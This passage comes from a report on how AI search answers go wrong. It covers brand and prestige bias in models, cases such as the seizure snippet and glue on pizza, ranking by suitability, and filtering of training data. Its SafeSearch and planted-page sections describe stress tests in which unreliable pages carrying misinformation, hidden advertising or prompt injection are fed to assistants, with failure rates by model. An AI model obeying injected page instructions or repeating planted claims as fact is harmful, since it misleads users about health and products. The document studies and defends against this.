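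Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strong instruction to judge papers by their abstracts reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction slightly increased it for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini as a group. Both instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its effect on their choices, so a developer who checked only the explanations would underestimate that effect.

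Chen and Koudas ran controlled tests of position and brand names. They showed the models eight real sources for each question and rotated the order so that every source appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. For ChatGPT, a high search rank therefore helps a page both by getting it into the model's input and by placing it near the start.

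To test the effect of brand names, Chen and Koudas gave the models descriptions of five products and asked for a ranking, sometimes hiding the names. To allow for random variation, they compared the results with those from repeating the same prompt. With ChatGPT's model, revealing the brands changed which products reached the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did, and with Gemini's, 3.3 times as much. Revealing the names of the publishers that had written about the products had a smaller effect (1.3 and 1.6 times).

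The names still mattered when the researchers told the model they had assigned them at random. ChatGPT's model put the same description in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. But fame did not always help. Spectrum, a large American internet provider, reached the top three much less often when the prompt included its name, while the little-known software company Loopio did better.

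## Recorded cases: how a fetched page becomes harmful advice

After an assistant fetches a page, software must extract an answer from it. This step can turn accurate first-aid advice into dangerous instructions, or a joke into a recommendation. Few of the pages in the best-documented cases seem to have been popular.

### How extraction loses a warning

A featured snippet is a box in Google's search results that contains a short passage from a web page. Google shows one when it expects that passage to give people the answer they want, and says the format is useful for people talking to a device.

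In October 2021, a Twitter user searched Google for what to do after a seizure, and the snippet listed things not to do as if they were instructions. The Verge confirmed the report, according to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*. Following such instructions could cause injuries. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the US health agency CDC, advises against holding the person down or putting anything in their mouth, which can hurt their teeth or jaw.

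Software can reverse advice like this while copying every word correctly, because it may score each passage separately from the rest of the page. Suppose a page has the heading "Do not do any of the following" above a list that begins "Hold the person down" and "Put something in their mouth". The list items score well because they read like first-aid instructions. The heading scores badly because it doesn't answer anything by itself, so the software leaves it out. The CDC's page is safer to split into passages because each of these items starts with "Don't".

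Google's Pandu Nayak also attributed the seizure snippet to an extraction error. *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, by the journalist Adi Robertson, reports that Nayak discussed it in 2022 while presenting two other improvements to snippets. One was a consensus check, which compares a possible answer with other top results that Google considers high quality, and the other was better detection of questions about things that never happened. Google had once answered a question about when Snoopy assassinated Lincoln with the date of Lincoln's death. It said the new system had reduced such snippets by 40%.

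Nayak acknowledged that neither change would have prevented the seizure snippet, which depended on whether Google's software could "appropriately extract enough of the context". A consensus check might even have supported the snippet, because good first-aid pages also mention holding the person down, as something to avoid. Software that matched only the actions would treat those pages as agreeing with it.

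The same cut would reverse the advice on a famous page or an obscure one, so popularity isn't needed to explain an error like this. Deliberate manipulation isn't needed either. Search Engine Land reviewed earlier bad snippets and concluded that most came from poor choices by Google's software. It found one of them even worse when a Google Home speaker read it aloud to listeners, who cannot glance at the rest of the page.

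### Glue, rocks and glass

In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States, and people soon shared screenshots of strange ones. One, about cheese sliding off pizza, suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce.

Landymore, in *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, traces the advice to put glue on pizza to an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was almost certainly a joke. The comment had eight upvotes and appeared in an equally obscure thread. The thread's top comment gave the sensible answer that the pizza had too much sauce. Reddit usually puts comments with more votes higher, so a system that followed the votes in this thread would probably have given better advice. But a low minimum score would not have kept the joke out, because eight votes is more than the five that *DataComp-LM* required for its upvoted explanations.

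Reddit is one of the most visited sites on the web, which may have helped Google's software find the thread. The case is therefore evidence against page engagement as the cause, but not against site popularity.

Landymore blames training models on huge amounts of web text, and notes that Google had agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for access to its posts. Retrieval is a likelier cause. In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explains that the feature is tied to the company's ranking systems and should show only information that top web results support.

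Another Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day. One of its sources was *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a post on the website of ResFrac, a small software company. ResFrac had copied the opening of an article from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, because the article's photo showed a geophysicist who advises the company.

The Onion article contained no warning for extraction to remove. It quotes an invented scientist on the vitamins and minerals in gravel. Readers of The Onion know from its name that the article is a joke, but ResFrac, a company that works with geologists, copied the text to its own website, so part of the context was missing before Google's software processed the page.

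Reid described the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as a data void. Almost nobody had searched for it before the screenshots spread, and few pages treated it seriously. Neither the question nor the page that answered it was popular, so a shortage of pages explains the error better than popularity does.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and relied less on posts by ordinary users where they might mislead people. Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

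According to the same post, Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. At that rate, 100 million different queries could produce up to 14 violations. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the policies cover harmful or obscene content, and an answer can be wrong without being either. It also doesn't show how many people saw each violation, because it counts only unique queries.

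In June 2024, The Verge reported that Google was again recommending glue to people who asked how much to put on a pizza. This time the Overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Roytburg (2024) suggests in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that news coverage was feeding the error, although Fortune reporters got no Overview when they tried similar searches.

Roytburg compares this to Google bombing, a prank in which people linked to a page using a particular phrase until it ranked first for that phrase. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official biography. Google bombing depended on the number of links, but the return of the glue answer may not have. The viral story led journalists to write pages that matched an unusual question, and Google's software then made those pages harmful by repeating the advice without the context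 that showed they were mocking it.

Ordinary snippets had produced similar errors before AI Overviews. Full Fact (2023) reported on two snippets that listed health benefits of eating glass, one of which called it "a great source of silicon". Both seem to have disappeared after the charity contacted Google and Emergent Mind, a website connected with the snippets. Google says its systems prevent snippets that break its policies on dangerous or medical content, but they did not stop these two. Few reliable pages are likely to discuss the benefits of eating glass, so this was probably another data void.

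### Health answers in 2026

Google's health errors were harder to recognise than the advice about rocks. In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation in which health experts found false or misleading AI Overviews about liver tests, cancer and mental health.

The best-described example came from a search for the normal range for liver blood tests. The Guardian's follow-up, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, reported that the Overview gave many numbers but did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. The Overview did not warn them, so some might have skipped further care they needed.

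Google removed the Overviews for two searches about liver tests. The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test, and still got an Overview. Overviews about cancer and mental health also stayed up, including some that experts had called "completely wrong". Google replied that these linked to well-known and reputable sources and included guidance on when to seek expert advice. Search Engine Journal reported that Google also called many of the Guardian's examples "incomplete screenshots".

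Better sources might not have fixed the liver answer. A range that is correct for one patient can be wrong for another, and the search did not include information about who was asking, just as the request to Alexa did not include the girl's age. The evidence therefore supports two causes, lost context and a failure to assess who was asking. The coverage does not identify the source of the numbers, and nothing indicates that they came from a viral page.

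People may also miss Google's own warnings. In February 2026, the Guardian reported that no safety warning appeared when users first saw AI-written medical advice. The warnings appeared below the AI Overview in a smaller, lighter font, according to the version of the report in the Irish Examiner, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. The company disputed neither point.

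A French test from October 2026 comes closer to a popularity problem. *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* (Mendès France, 2026) found that all 24 AI Overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without any warning about the author. The Paris hospital authority had removed Perronne as head of a department in 2020 over remarks it considered unworthy. He also defends the idea of a chronic form of Lyme disease, which 24 medical societies reject.

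A request for a book about Lyme disease is open-ended, so popularity could decide the answer, and a controversial author may attract more sales, links and press coverage than a cautious one. But an AI could also recommend the controversial author if there were few French books on the subject. Comparing the recommendations with the sales and links of the available books would help separate the two explanations.

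### Planted pages

Reporters have also tested assistants by publishing false pages. Germain, a BBC technology journalist, falsely claimed on a personal website to be a champion hot dog eater. Less than 24 hours later, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Futurism. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as true. The other assistants sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, but a small edit by Germain seemed to stop these warnings.

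The assistants probably relied on the page because nobody else had written about the subject. Popularity is an unlikely explanation, since a page less than a day old has had little time to collect links or clicks.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that people have always tricked search engines, but that a search engine at least shows which page a claim came from. A reader who finds a boast on the boaster's own website can discount it. An assistant that repeats the boast as fact removes that clue, even if it copies the words correctly.

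Companies can exploit the same weakness to promote their products, even without a data void. Germain described a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. These open-ended requests usually match many pages, so a planted page can be cited even when better ones exist.

Harmful advice can also come from forums. 404 Media reported on Cornell research into agents that search the web and write long, cited answers. The agents cited user-generated content, such as Reddit posts, for roughly half of all queries. A single planted Reddit comment could influence the answers to a whole group of related questions. Like the glue joke, such a comment may benefit from the site's standing even if it has few votes itself.

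### Counting the causes

The table lists the best-supported cause of each case and anything else that may have contributed. "Too few pages" means reliable pages on the subject were scarce.

| Case | Popularity of the source | Best-supported cause | Possible contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa and the penny challenge | Minor site, viral stunt | Lost context | Failure to judge the person asking |
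| Seizure snippet | Unknown | Lost context | None known |
| Eating glass | Unknown | Too few pages | None known |
| Glue on pizza | Eight upvotes, on a popular site | Lost context | Site popularity |
| Eating rocks | Small company's site | Too few pages | Lost context |
| Glue again, citing the news | Widely covered story | Popularity | Lost context |
| Liver test ranges | Unknown | Lost context | Failure to judge the person asking |
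| Lyme disease book | Unknown | Unclear | Popularity |
| Hot dog champion | Less than a day old | Too few pages | Lost context |

Lost context is the main cause in four of the nine cases, a shortage of pages in three, and popularity in one. Grok's headlines about a missile strike and a basketball player would add two more cases caused by popularity, since bursts of posts produced both.

These numbers cannot show how common each cause is, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and a journalist or fact-checker thought worth reporting. Readers can easily see that advice to eat rocks is absurd, but they may accept a false cure that they already believe in and that hundreds of pages repeat. The tally therefore probably understates the share of errors that popularity causes. Only one case, the Alexa case from 2021, involves a child or a viral stunt, so the tally is weak evidence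 of how current assistants would answer the girl's request.

Public databases of AI incidents have much the same gap. One entry, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), bases its description of the health errors on a news article. Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's own platform, and that users have no way to report it. Independent researchers therefore cannot measure it.

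Health charities have asked the British government to help close this gap. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 British organisations had signed an open letter as of November 2026. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, says the letter calls for safety standards and for proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patients.

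### Testing assistants with unsafe pages

Controlled tests avoid the bias of news reports because researchers choose the cases in advance and count the failures. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models with 300 harmless requests. For each request, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, and the researchers added it to the end of a list of five real Google results. They checked whether the answer contained the harm the page was designed to cause.

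The requests covered five risks, with 60 cases each: misinformation, bias, hidden advertising, harmful advice or other output, and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant to take control of the model. The researchers ran every case three times. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

The results varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of runs when the software searched once, using the user's own words. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control over when to search, at 4.6%. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

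Misinformation was the most successful type of attack. With a single search, it produced unsafe answers 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for prompt injection. A model can learn to ignore instructions hidden in a web page, but false claims are harder to detect because they look much like the true ones around them.

GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe answers also depended on how it searched. The rate fell from 90.5% to 77.8% when the model could choose when to search, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" system, which breaks a question into parts and reviews its findings before answering. Dong and colleagues then varied the number of searches. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe answers without the deep research system.

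| Maximum searches | Model decides how many to use | Model has to use them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 43.7% |
| 9 | 74.3% | 36.7% |

Raising the search limit made almost no difference when the model could stop early, but forcing it to keep searching reduced the rate considerably. With the number of searches fixed, this simpler system was also safer than deep research. But the researchers added the unreliable page only to the first search, so later searches returned only real results. In a data void, further searches might return more bad pages.

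The rates measure how models respond after a bad page reaches them, and Dong and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world failure rates. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave the unsafe answer with the planted page and a safe answer without it. This removed cases the small model could resist, which probably raised the rates for the other models. The pages also described events after the models' training ended, so the models could not easily check them against their training data. The test was lenient in other ways, since it used only one bad page and put it last.

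In a smaller measurement of the real web, 380 of 8,933 highly ranked search results (4.3%) came from content farms, which publish large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money, or from similar sites. If these were spread evenly, about one in five sets of five results would contain at least one. They probably cluster around certain subjects, which would make the true proportion of affected sets lower.

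The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its answers to 46 of them from yes to no, or the reverse. Many of the changed answers were more accepting of risky or unproven treatments because the model had relied on personal stories or poor websites.

Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the model's instructions helped little. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results first cut unsafe answers by about half, although it caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many bad pages when asked to look for them, but it often relied on such pages when writing an answer.

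Users might not notice when the planted page has affected an answer. In tests where the models could decide when to search, an automatic rater gave their answers an average helpfulness score of 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it. The rater judged how useful an answer seemed and did not check whether it was true. Training an assistant on similar ratings would therefore do little to discourage these errors.

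## Ranking methods that score suitability separately

Correcting clicks for position removes one distortion from a popularity signal, but the corrected signal still measures appeal. A search engine can give each page a separate suitability score and decide how to combine it with relevance and popularity. Google's human raters already do something similar, grading a page's quality separately from how well it answers a search.

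### How Google's raters grade pages

Google publishes the manual it gives its raters. The latest edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), dates from September 2025. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) still described it as current in October 2026.

Raters use two scales. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and ignores the search. Needs Met measures how much the result helps the person searching, with ratings from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". In one of Google's examples, a search for the number of octaves on a guitar returns a box about pianos. The source page is fairly good, but the result fails because it answers the wrong question. "Fully Meets" is only for searches with one specific target, so no answer to "tell me a challenge to do" can receive it.

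Page Quality grading begins with a check for harm. Raters give the Lowest grade to any page that has a harmful purpose, could harm people, or is untrustworthy or spammy. They judge the remaining pages on qualities such as effort, originality, skill and accuracy, and on the reputation of the site and the author. Google tells them to ignore a site's traffic figures, because traffic is not evidence of a good or bad reputation.

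Google sets stricter standards for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. It puts a post about the viral Tide Pod challenge clearly in this group because the challenge caused deaths, but treats a hot sauce challenge as borderline because it is unlikely to cause more than discomfort. Medical claims must agree with well-established expert consensus. A page claiming that lemons cure cancer gets the Lowest grade, even if its author seems to be an expert.

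Raters have to consider the people most vulnerable to a page, not just typical users. A stunt video can therefore count as harmful even if most adults would recognise the danger. This partly makes up for the weakness of the Needs Met scale, which is based on what most people want from a search. But Page Quality still doesn't measure how well a page suits a particular person.

A page that shows a dangerous activity does not count as harmful if it discourages people from trying it, for example by explaining the risks. The article behind Alexa's penny reply would probably have passed, because it warned parents about the stunt. Raters grade Page Quality on the whole page even when the search engine displays only an extract, so they could miss that the extract left out the warning. They are more likely to catch the omission when they grade Needs Met. If a result shows its answer directly, they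 base that grade largely on the displayed text, and they have to fail harmful content that the person clearly wasn't looking for.

### How much weight authority gets

Google uses the grades to compare its current results with those from a proposed change, not to rank individual pages directly. According to Rijo, it ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023, which, along with other tests, led to 4,781 changes. Raters cannot grade the whole web, so the ranking software needs other ways to identify good pages.

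Google looks for pages that show experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which it abbreviates as E-E-A-T. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a Google help page as saying that E-E-A-T "isn't a specific ranking factor", but that Google's systems use a mix of factors to identify pages that have it. The systems give these pages "even more weight" on topics where bad information could do serious damage. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists "expertise of sources" among the signals its search uses.

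Google has not disclosed the full mix of factors, their weights, or exactly how its software identifies searches about high-stakes topics. In November 2026, it opened a website collecting its ranking guidance. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises the site's general principles, which are that users come first, the systems treat all types of results consistently, and Google tests changes rigorously.

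The rater manual cannot fill these gaps. Google's John Mueller wrote in May 2026 that it is "not a guide for search ranking", though Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that it describes the pages Google wants to rank. Google rewrote much of the manual around expertise, authority and trust in July 2018, and weeks later a ranking update sharply changed the positions of health and medical sites. The timing is a hint that authority can matter a lot, but it doesn't show which signals caused the changes.

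It is also unclear how much a website's standing affects the ranking of its individual pages. Google designs its ranking systems to work mainly on individual pages but also uses signals about whole sites. Those signals could raise a bad page on a strong site, as may have happened with the glue joke on Reddit, or hold back good advice on an obscure one.

### Weighting and gating

A separate suitability score protects people only if it influences the ranking enough. One option is weighting, which adds suitability to the other scores. Another is gating, which removes every page below a minimum suitability before ranking the rest.

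Suppose a system is choosing between a dangerous stunt, A, and a balancing game, B.

| | Relevance | Popularity | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Balancing game B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

If relevance has a weight of 0.5, popularity 0.4 and suitability 0.1, the totals are

A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.835

B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.705

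The stunt ranks first because, with these weights, an extra 0.1 in popularity offsets a 0.4 loss in suitability. Even with a suitability of zero, the stunt would score 0.83.

The designer could move some weight from popularity to suitability. The game overtakes the stunt when suitability's weight reaches about 0.19, and at 0.2 it leads by 0.760 to 0.745. But that lead is so small that lowering the game's relevance from 0.90 to 0.85 would reduce its total to 0.735 and put the stunt ahead again.

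A gate with a minimum suitability of 0.5 removes the stunt however popular or relevant it is. The raters' initial check for harm works similarly, since good writing cannot make up for failing it. Google's description of how its software treats authority sounds more like weighting.

Multiplying the three scores is a compromise. The stunt gets 0.043 and the game 0.342, so low suitability is much harder to offset. But low popularity also becomes harder to offset. A new game that nobody has clicked on would score zero and rank below the stunt, whereas a gate would remove the stunt and leave the new game available.

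### When the suitability score is wrong

After applying the gate, the system ranks any remaining activities by the original weighted total. The gate's accuracy depends on the score it uses, and the table shows what happens if the software misjudges either activity.

| Suitability scores | Weighted total, A | Weighted total, B | Winner without a gate | Winner with a gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
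| Both correct | 0.835 | 0.705 | Stunt | Game |
| Stunt wrongly given 0.55 | 0.885 | 0.705 | Stunt | Stunt |
| Game wrongly given 0.45 | 0.835 | 0.655 | Stunt | Neither |

In the second row, the stunt passes the gate and ranks first because it is popular. In the third, the gate removes a good game. Under weighting, the same error lowers the game's score by only 0.05, so mistakes near the threshold matter more under gating.

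Popularity can also make a fairly accurate gate less effective. Suppose five of the most popular candidates are dangerous stunts, and the gate catches 90% of dangerous content. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one stunt gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That stunt will rank near the top because it is popular. The errors would probably be related, though. Five videos of the same stunt might all pass because they use the same harmless-looking words.

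The protection is weaker still if the suitability score depends on attention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists a website's "network centrality", a score like PageRank, among the quality signals that Facebook has used. A filter based on links would tend to let through heavily linked pages, including some that people had linked to as warnings.

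How strict a gate should be depends on the request. Thousands of safe activities would suit a bored child, so wrongly removing one game does little harm, and the designer can set a high minimum suitability score. A parent who searches for "penny challenge" has fewer good pages available, and a strict gate might remove the fire department's warning along with the stunt, creating a data void. Google's raters make a similar distinction. They fail harmful content on the Needs Met scale only when the person clearly wasn't looking for it.

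### Measuring help and harm in search results

Developers also need to test whether a ranking keeps harmful pages away from people, because relevance grades like those in the Baidu and Sogou studies don't measure this.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search systems on shared tasks, ran tracks on health misinformation from 2019 to 2022. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes the 2020 tasks, which used news articles from the first four months of that year and questions about COVID-19. Each question came with a yes-or-no answer based on evidence. A helpful article was useful, credible and correct, while a harmful one was useful but incorrect. "Useful" meant roughly "relevant", so an article had to address the question to count as harmful. One task was to find all the harmful articles, and the other was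 to rank helpful articles above harmful ones.

In 2021, the organisers gave each system two scores for "compatibility", or agreement with an ideal ranking. One compared the system's results with a ranking of helpful pages, and the other with a ranking of harmful pages. The overall score was the first minus the second.

In a simplified version, suppose the ideal helpful ranking is H1, H2, H3 and the ideal harmful one is X1, X2, X3. A system returns H1, X1, H2. Its helpful score is based on the share of its top results that also appear in the same number of top results on the helpful list. That share is 1 for the first result, 1/2 for the first two and 2/3 for all three, which averages 0.72. The same calculation for the harmful list gives 0.28, so the difference is 0.44. If the system swaps its first two results, the helpful score falls to 0.39 and the harmful score rises to 0.61, so the difference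 becomes −0.22. Both versions return the same three pages, but the second puts the harmful one first, where people are most likely to click.

*DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) gives results that show why both scores matter. The table covers three of the systems that year.

| System | Agreement with helpful | Agreement with harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest harm score | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
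| Best difference | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.042 |
| Another system | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.041 |

The system with the lowest harm score found few harmful pages, but it also found almost nothing useful. The other two systems had nearly the same difference between their helpful and harmful scores, although one found more of both kinds of page. The difference alone doesn't show this, and a developer who cares more about avoiding harm might prefer the system that found fewer. Even the system with the best difference matched the harmful ranking almost as closely as the helpful one. These systems are now five years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current search engines.

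Later work tests written answers rather than ranked pages. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023) reused 100 questions from the 2021 and 2022 tracks, such as whether apple cider vinegar treats ear infections, and compared ChatGPT's answers with the official ones. This comparison measures correctness but not whether an answer suits the person who asked.

*Ask or Answer* (2026) comes closer to testing suitability. It evaluates systems that correct health misinformation in conversation, and scores factual reliability, dialogue quality and adaptation to the user separately. Adaptation covers whether the correction fits the user's apparent health literacy and commitment to the false belief, whether the user could follow the evidence, and whether the system suggests safe next steps when needed. Scoring these separately matters because a reply could be friendly and easy to follow but factually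 wrong.

### What platforms found beyond engagement

Social media companies have tested other signals on far more people than academic researchers can reach. Cunningham and colleagues gathered public evidence and the experience of 18 workshop participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish engagement from quality scores, which don't depend on the viewer, and from surveys that ask users about a particular post.

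Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But several companies found that adding other signals benefited them later, even when it reduced use at first.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | More users kept coming back |
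| YouTube lowers the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered within three months, then rose above that of a comparison group |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a test group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity overall after two years |

An experiment of only a few weeks would have favoured the wrong choice in all three cases. But the evidence comes mostly from company statements and leaked documents, and companies may be more willing to publicise changes that worked. More use also doesn't mean less harm, and watch time is itself a form of engagement.

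Surveys can record what people think of a post after seeing it. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos and has trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Such predictions can be weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation.

Even so, ranking posts by predicted survey answers has improved what people see in some tests. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would consider them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it used signs of dislike, such as clicks on a post's X, to predict which posts others would dislike. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10% and raised several survey scores.

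Like Google, Facebook has treated high-stakes subjects differently. In 2021, it stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop had changed their ranking for civic and health content. Several participants had found that engagement and quality conflicted more on these subjects, which gave platforms a reason to make such changes. An internal Facebook analysis found that the most widely seen posts were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world".

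Some platforms still count engagement but give more weight to posts that appeal to a varied audience. Facebook found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be better than those popular with only one side. This method could help with partisan anger, but probably not with the penny stunt, which children from families of any political view might enjoy watching.

### Who decides what is suitable

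Replacing popularity with authority has its own risks, because experts can be wrong and official advice can be out of date. A test like TREC's depends on the same judgments, since its correct answers reflect medical practice at the time. If that practice changes, a system could lose points for giving the updated advice.

Google's manual partly addresses this by requiring raters to give harmful misinformation the Lowest grade regardless of its source, so qualifications alone should not protect a page. Raters are not supposed to penalise claims that people can reasonably debate. Software that measured authority by job titles might have favoured Christian Perronne's book on Lyme disease, while a rater who checked it against medical consensus probably would not have. Neither approach would work if the consensus were wrong.

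Ranking by authority can also exclude people without formal credentials. Google's instructions to its human raters allow for this by treating personal experience as valuable on some health topics. A forum where people discuss coping with liver cancer treatment can earn a high grade, although advice on which treatment to choose should come from experts. Raters are also not supposed to mark down small websites just because nobody has written about them. Ranking software may not reflect these instructions as closely, and it can favour some groups unintentionally, as the rebuilt GPT-3 filter did when it scored student newspapers.

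The raters are another source of bias. Google asks them to represent the cultural standards of their area, which may serve minorities there poorly. They are also unevenly spread across regions. In 2023, about 7,000 of the 16,000 raters worked in North America and only 1,000 in Latin America, according to Rijo.

A company that asks users what they consider suitable still influences the answers, because it writes the question. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" as a survey question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That choice may have made the survey more useful for reducing misinformation, but it also made the answers less independent evidence that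 users wanted the change.

Leaving suitability out of the ranking is also a choice with consequences. The chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal feeds included quality signals. A company that ranks purely by popularity has chosen appeal as its standard. Publishing the definition of suitability at least lets outsiders challenge it. Google publishes the definition its raters use, but outsiders cannot check how closely its software follows the same standards.

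A narrower definition may be easier to defend. People are more likely to agree that an assistant shouldn't suggest electrical stunts to children than on which news sources are authoritative. Narrow goals also seem easier to achieve. One platform at the workshop reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it much harder to improve general well-being.

Protecting children this way still requires the system to know, or assume, that a child may be asking. Companies could let parents choose a stricter minimum, but few people change settings. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A children's mode on an assistant would probably reach far more families if it were on by default.

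## Training filters and checks on the answer

A ranking method can only reorder the pages a search engine holds, and it does not change what a language model learned in training. Developers can also filter the training text and check an assistant's answer before anyone sees it.

### Grading pages for educational value

Filters based on votes and links favour pages that people noticed. For Llama 3 and Phi-3, Meta and Microsoft instead used filters that look for educational content. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public version of this method, FineWeb-Edu. Its makers started with FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and built the filter in four steps:

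1. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The team trained a small model on 410,000 of these grades, so that it could predict a page's grade from an embedding of its text.
3. The small model graded the whole collection, which took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.
4. The team kept pages with a grade of 3 or more. These contained 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the collection.

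The grader builds up each page's grade point by point. A page gets its third point if it is appropriate for educational use and introduces ideas from school curricula. The instructions focus on knowledge for younger pupils because the grader might otherwise favour highly technical pages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses nearly the same instructions for other languages.

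The FineWeb team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Training on the educational pages raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, the science questions used in the "Brain Rot" experiment, from 46% to 57%. Both models were still weak, since guessing would score about 25% on MMLU.

The filter also favoured education and history over entertainment, business and travel, and the resulting model was worse at predicting text from Reddit. The filter therefore probably removes many posts about viral stunts, but because it grades teaching value rather than safety, it could also remove a fire department's two-line warning about a stunt.

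Style affects the grade too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their grades in all 26 subject areas tested. Human graders following the same instructions gave grades 0.77 points lower on average than a language model. That gap may not apply to ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose grades had changed most after rewriting.

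Filtering may also matter less as models grow. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough did best with no filter, and even benefited from text that developers usually consider poor. Their experiments concern how well models learn when good text is scarce, so they don't show that unfiltered models are safe.

### Removing or rewriting unsafe text

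Developers can grade pages for harm in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out duplicates, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal data. It lists detection of "individual harms" as future work, so the filter probably did not screen for dangerous stunts. Beam's developers also relied on later safety training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several alternatives to deleting harmful web pages. They graded pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher grade. A language model then rewrote pages graded 1 to 3 to explain their risks, producing about 100 billion tokens. They turned pages graded 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into moral lessons.

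They also insert copies of a warning marker at random places in unsafe text, with the copies amounting to 5% of the text's length. A model trained this way learns to predict the marker near harmful content. As the model writes, software can calculate how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation, and discard the half where it is most likely.

The table shows how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. Each model had received ordinary safety training and then a small amount of training on school maths problems, which can weaken the effects of safety training.

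| Training text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
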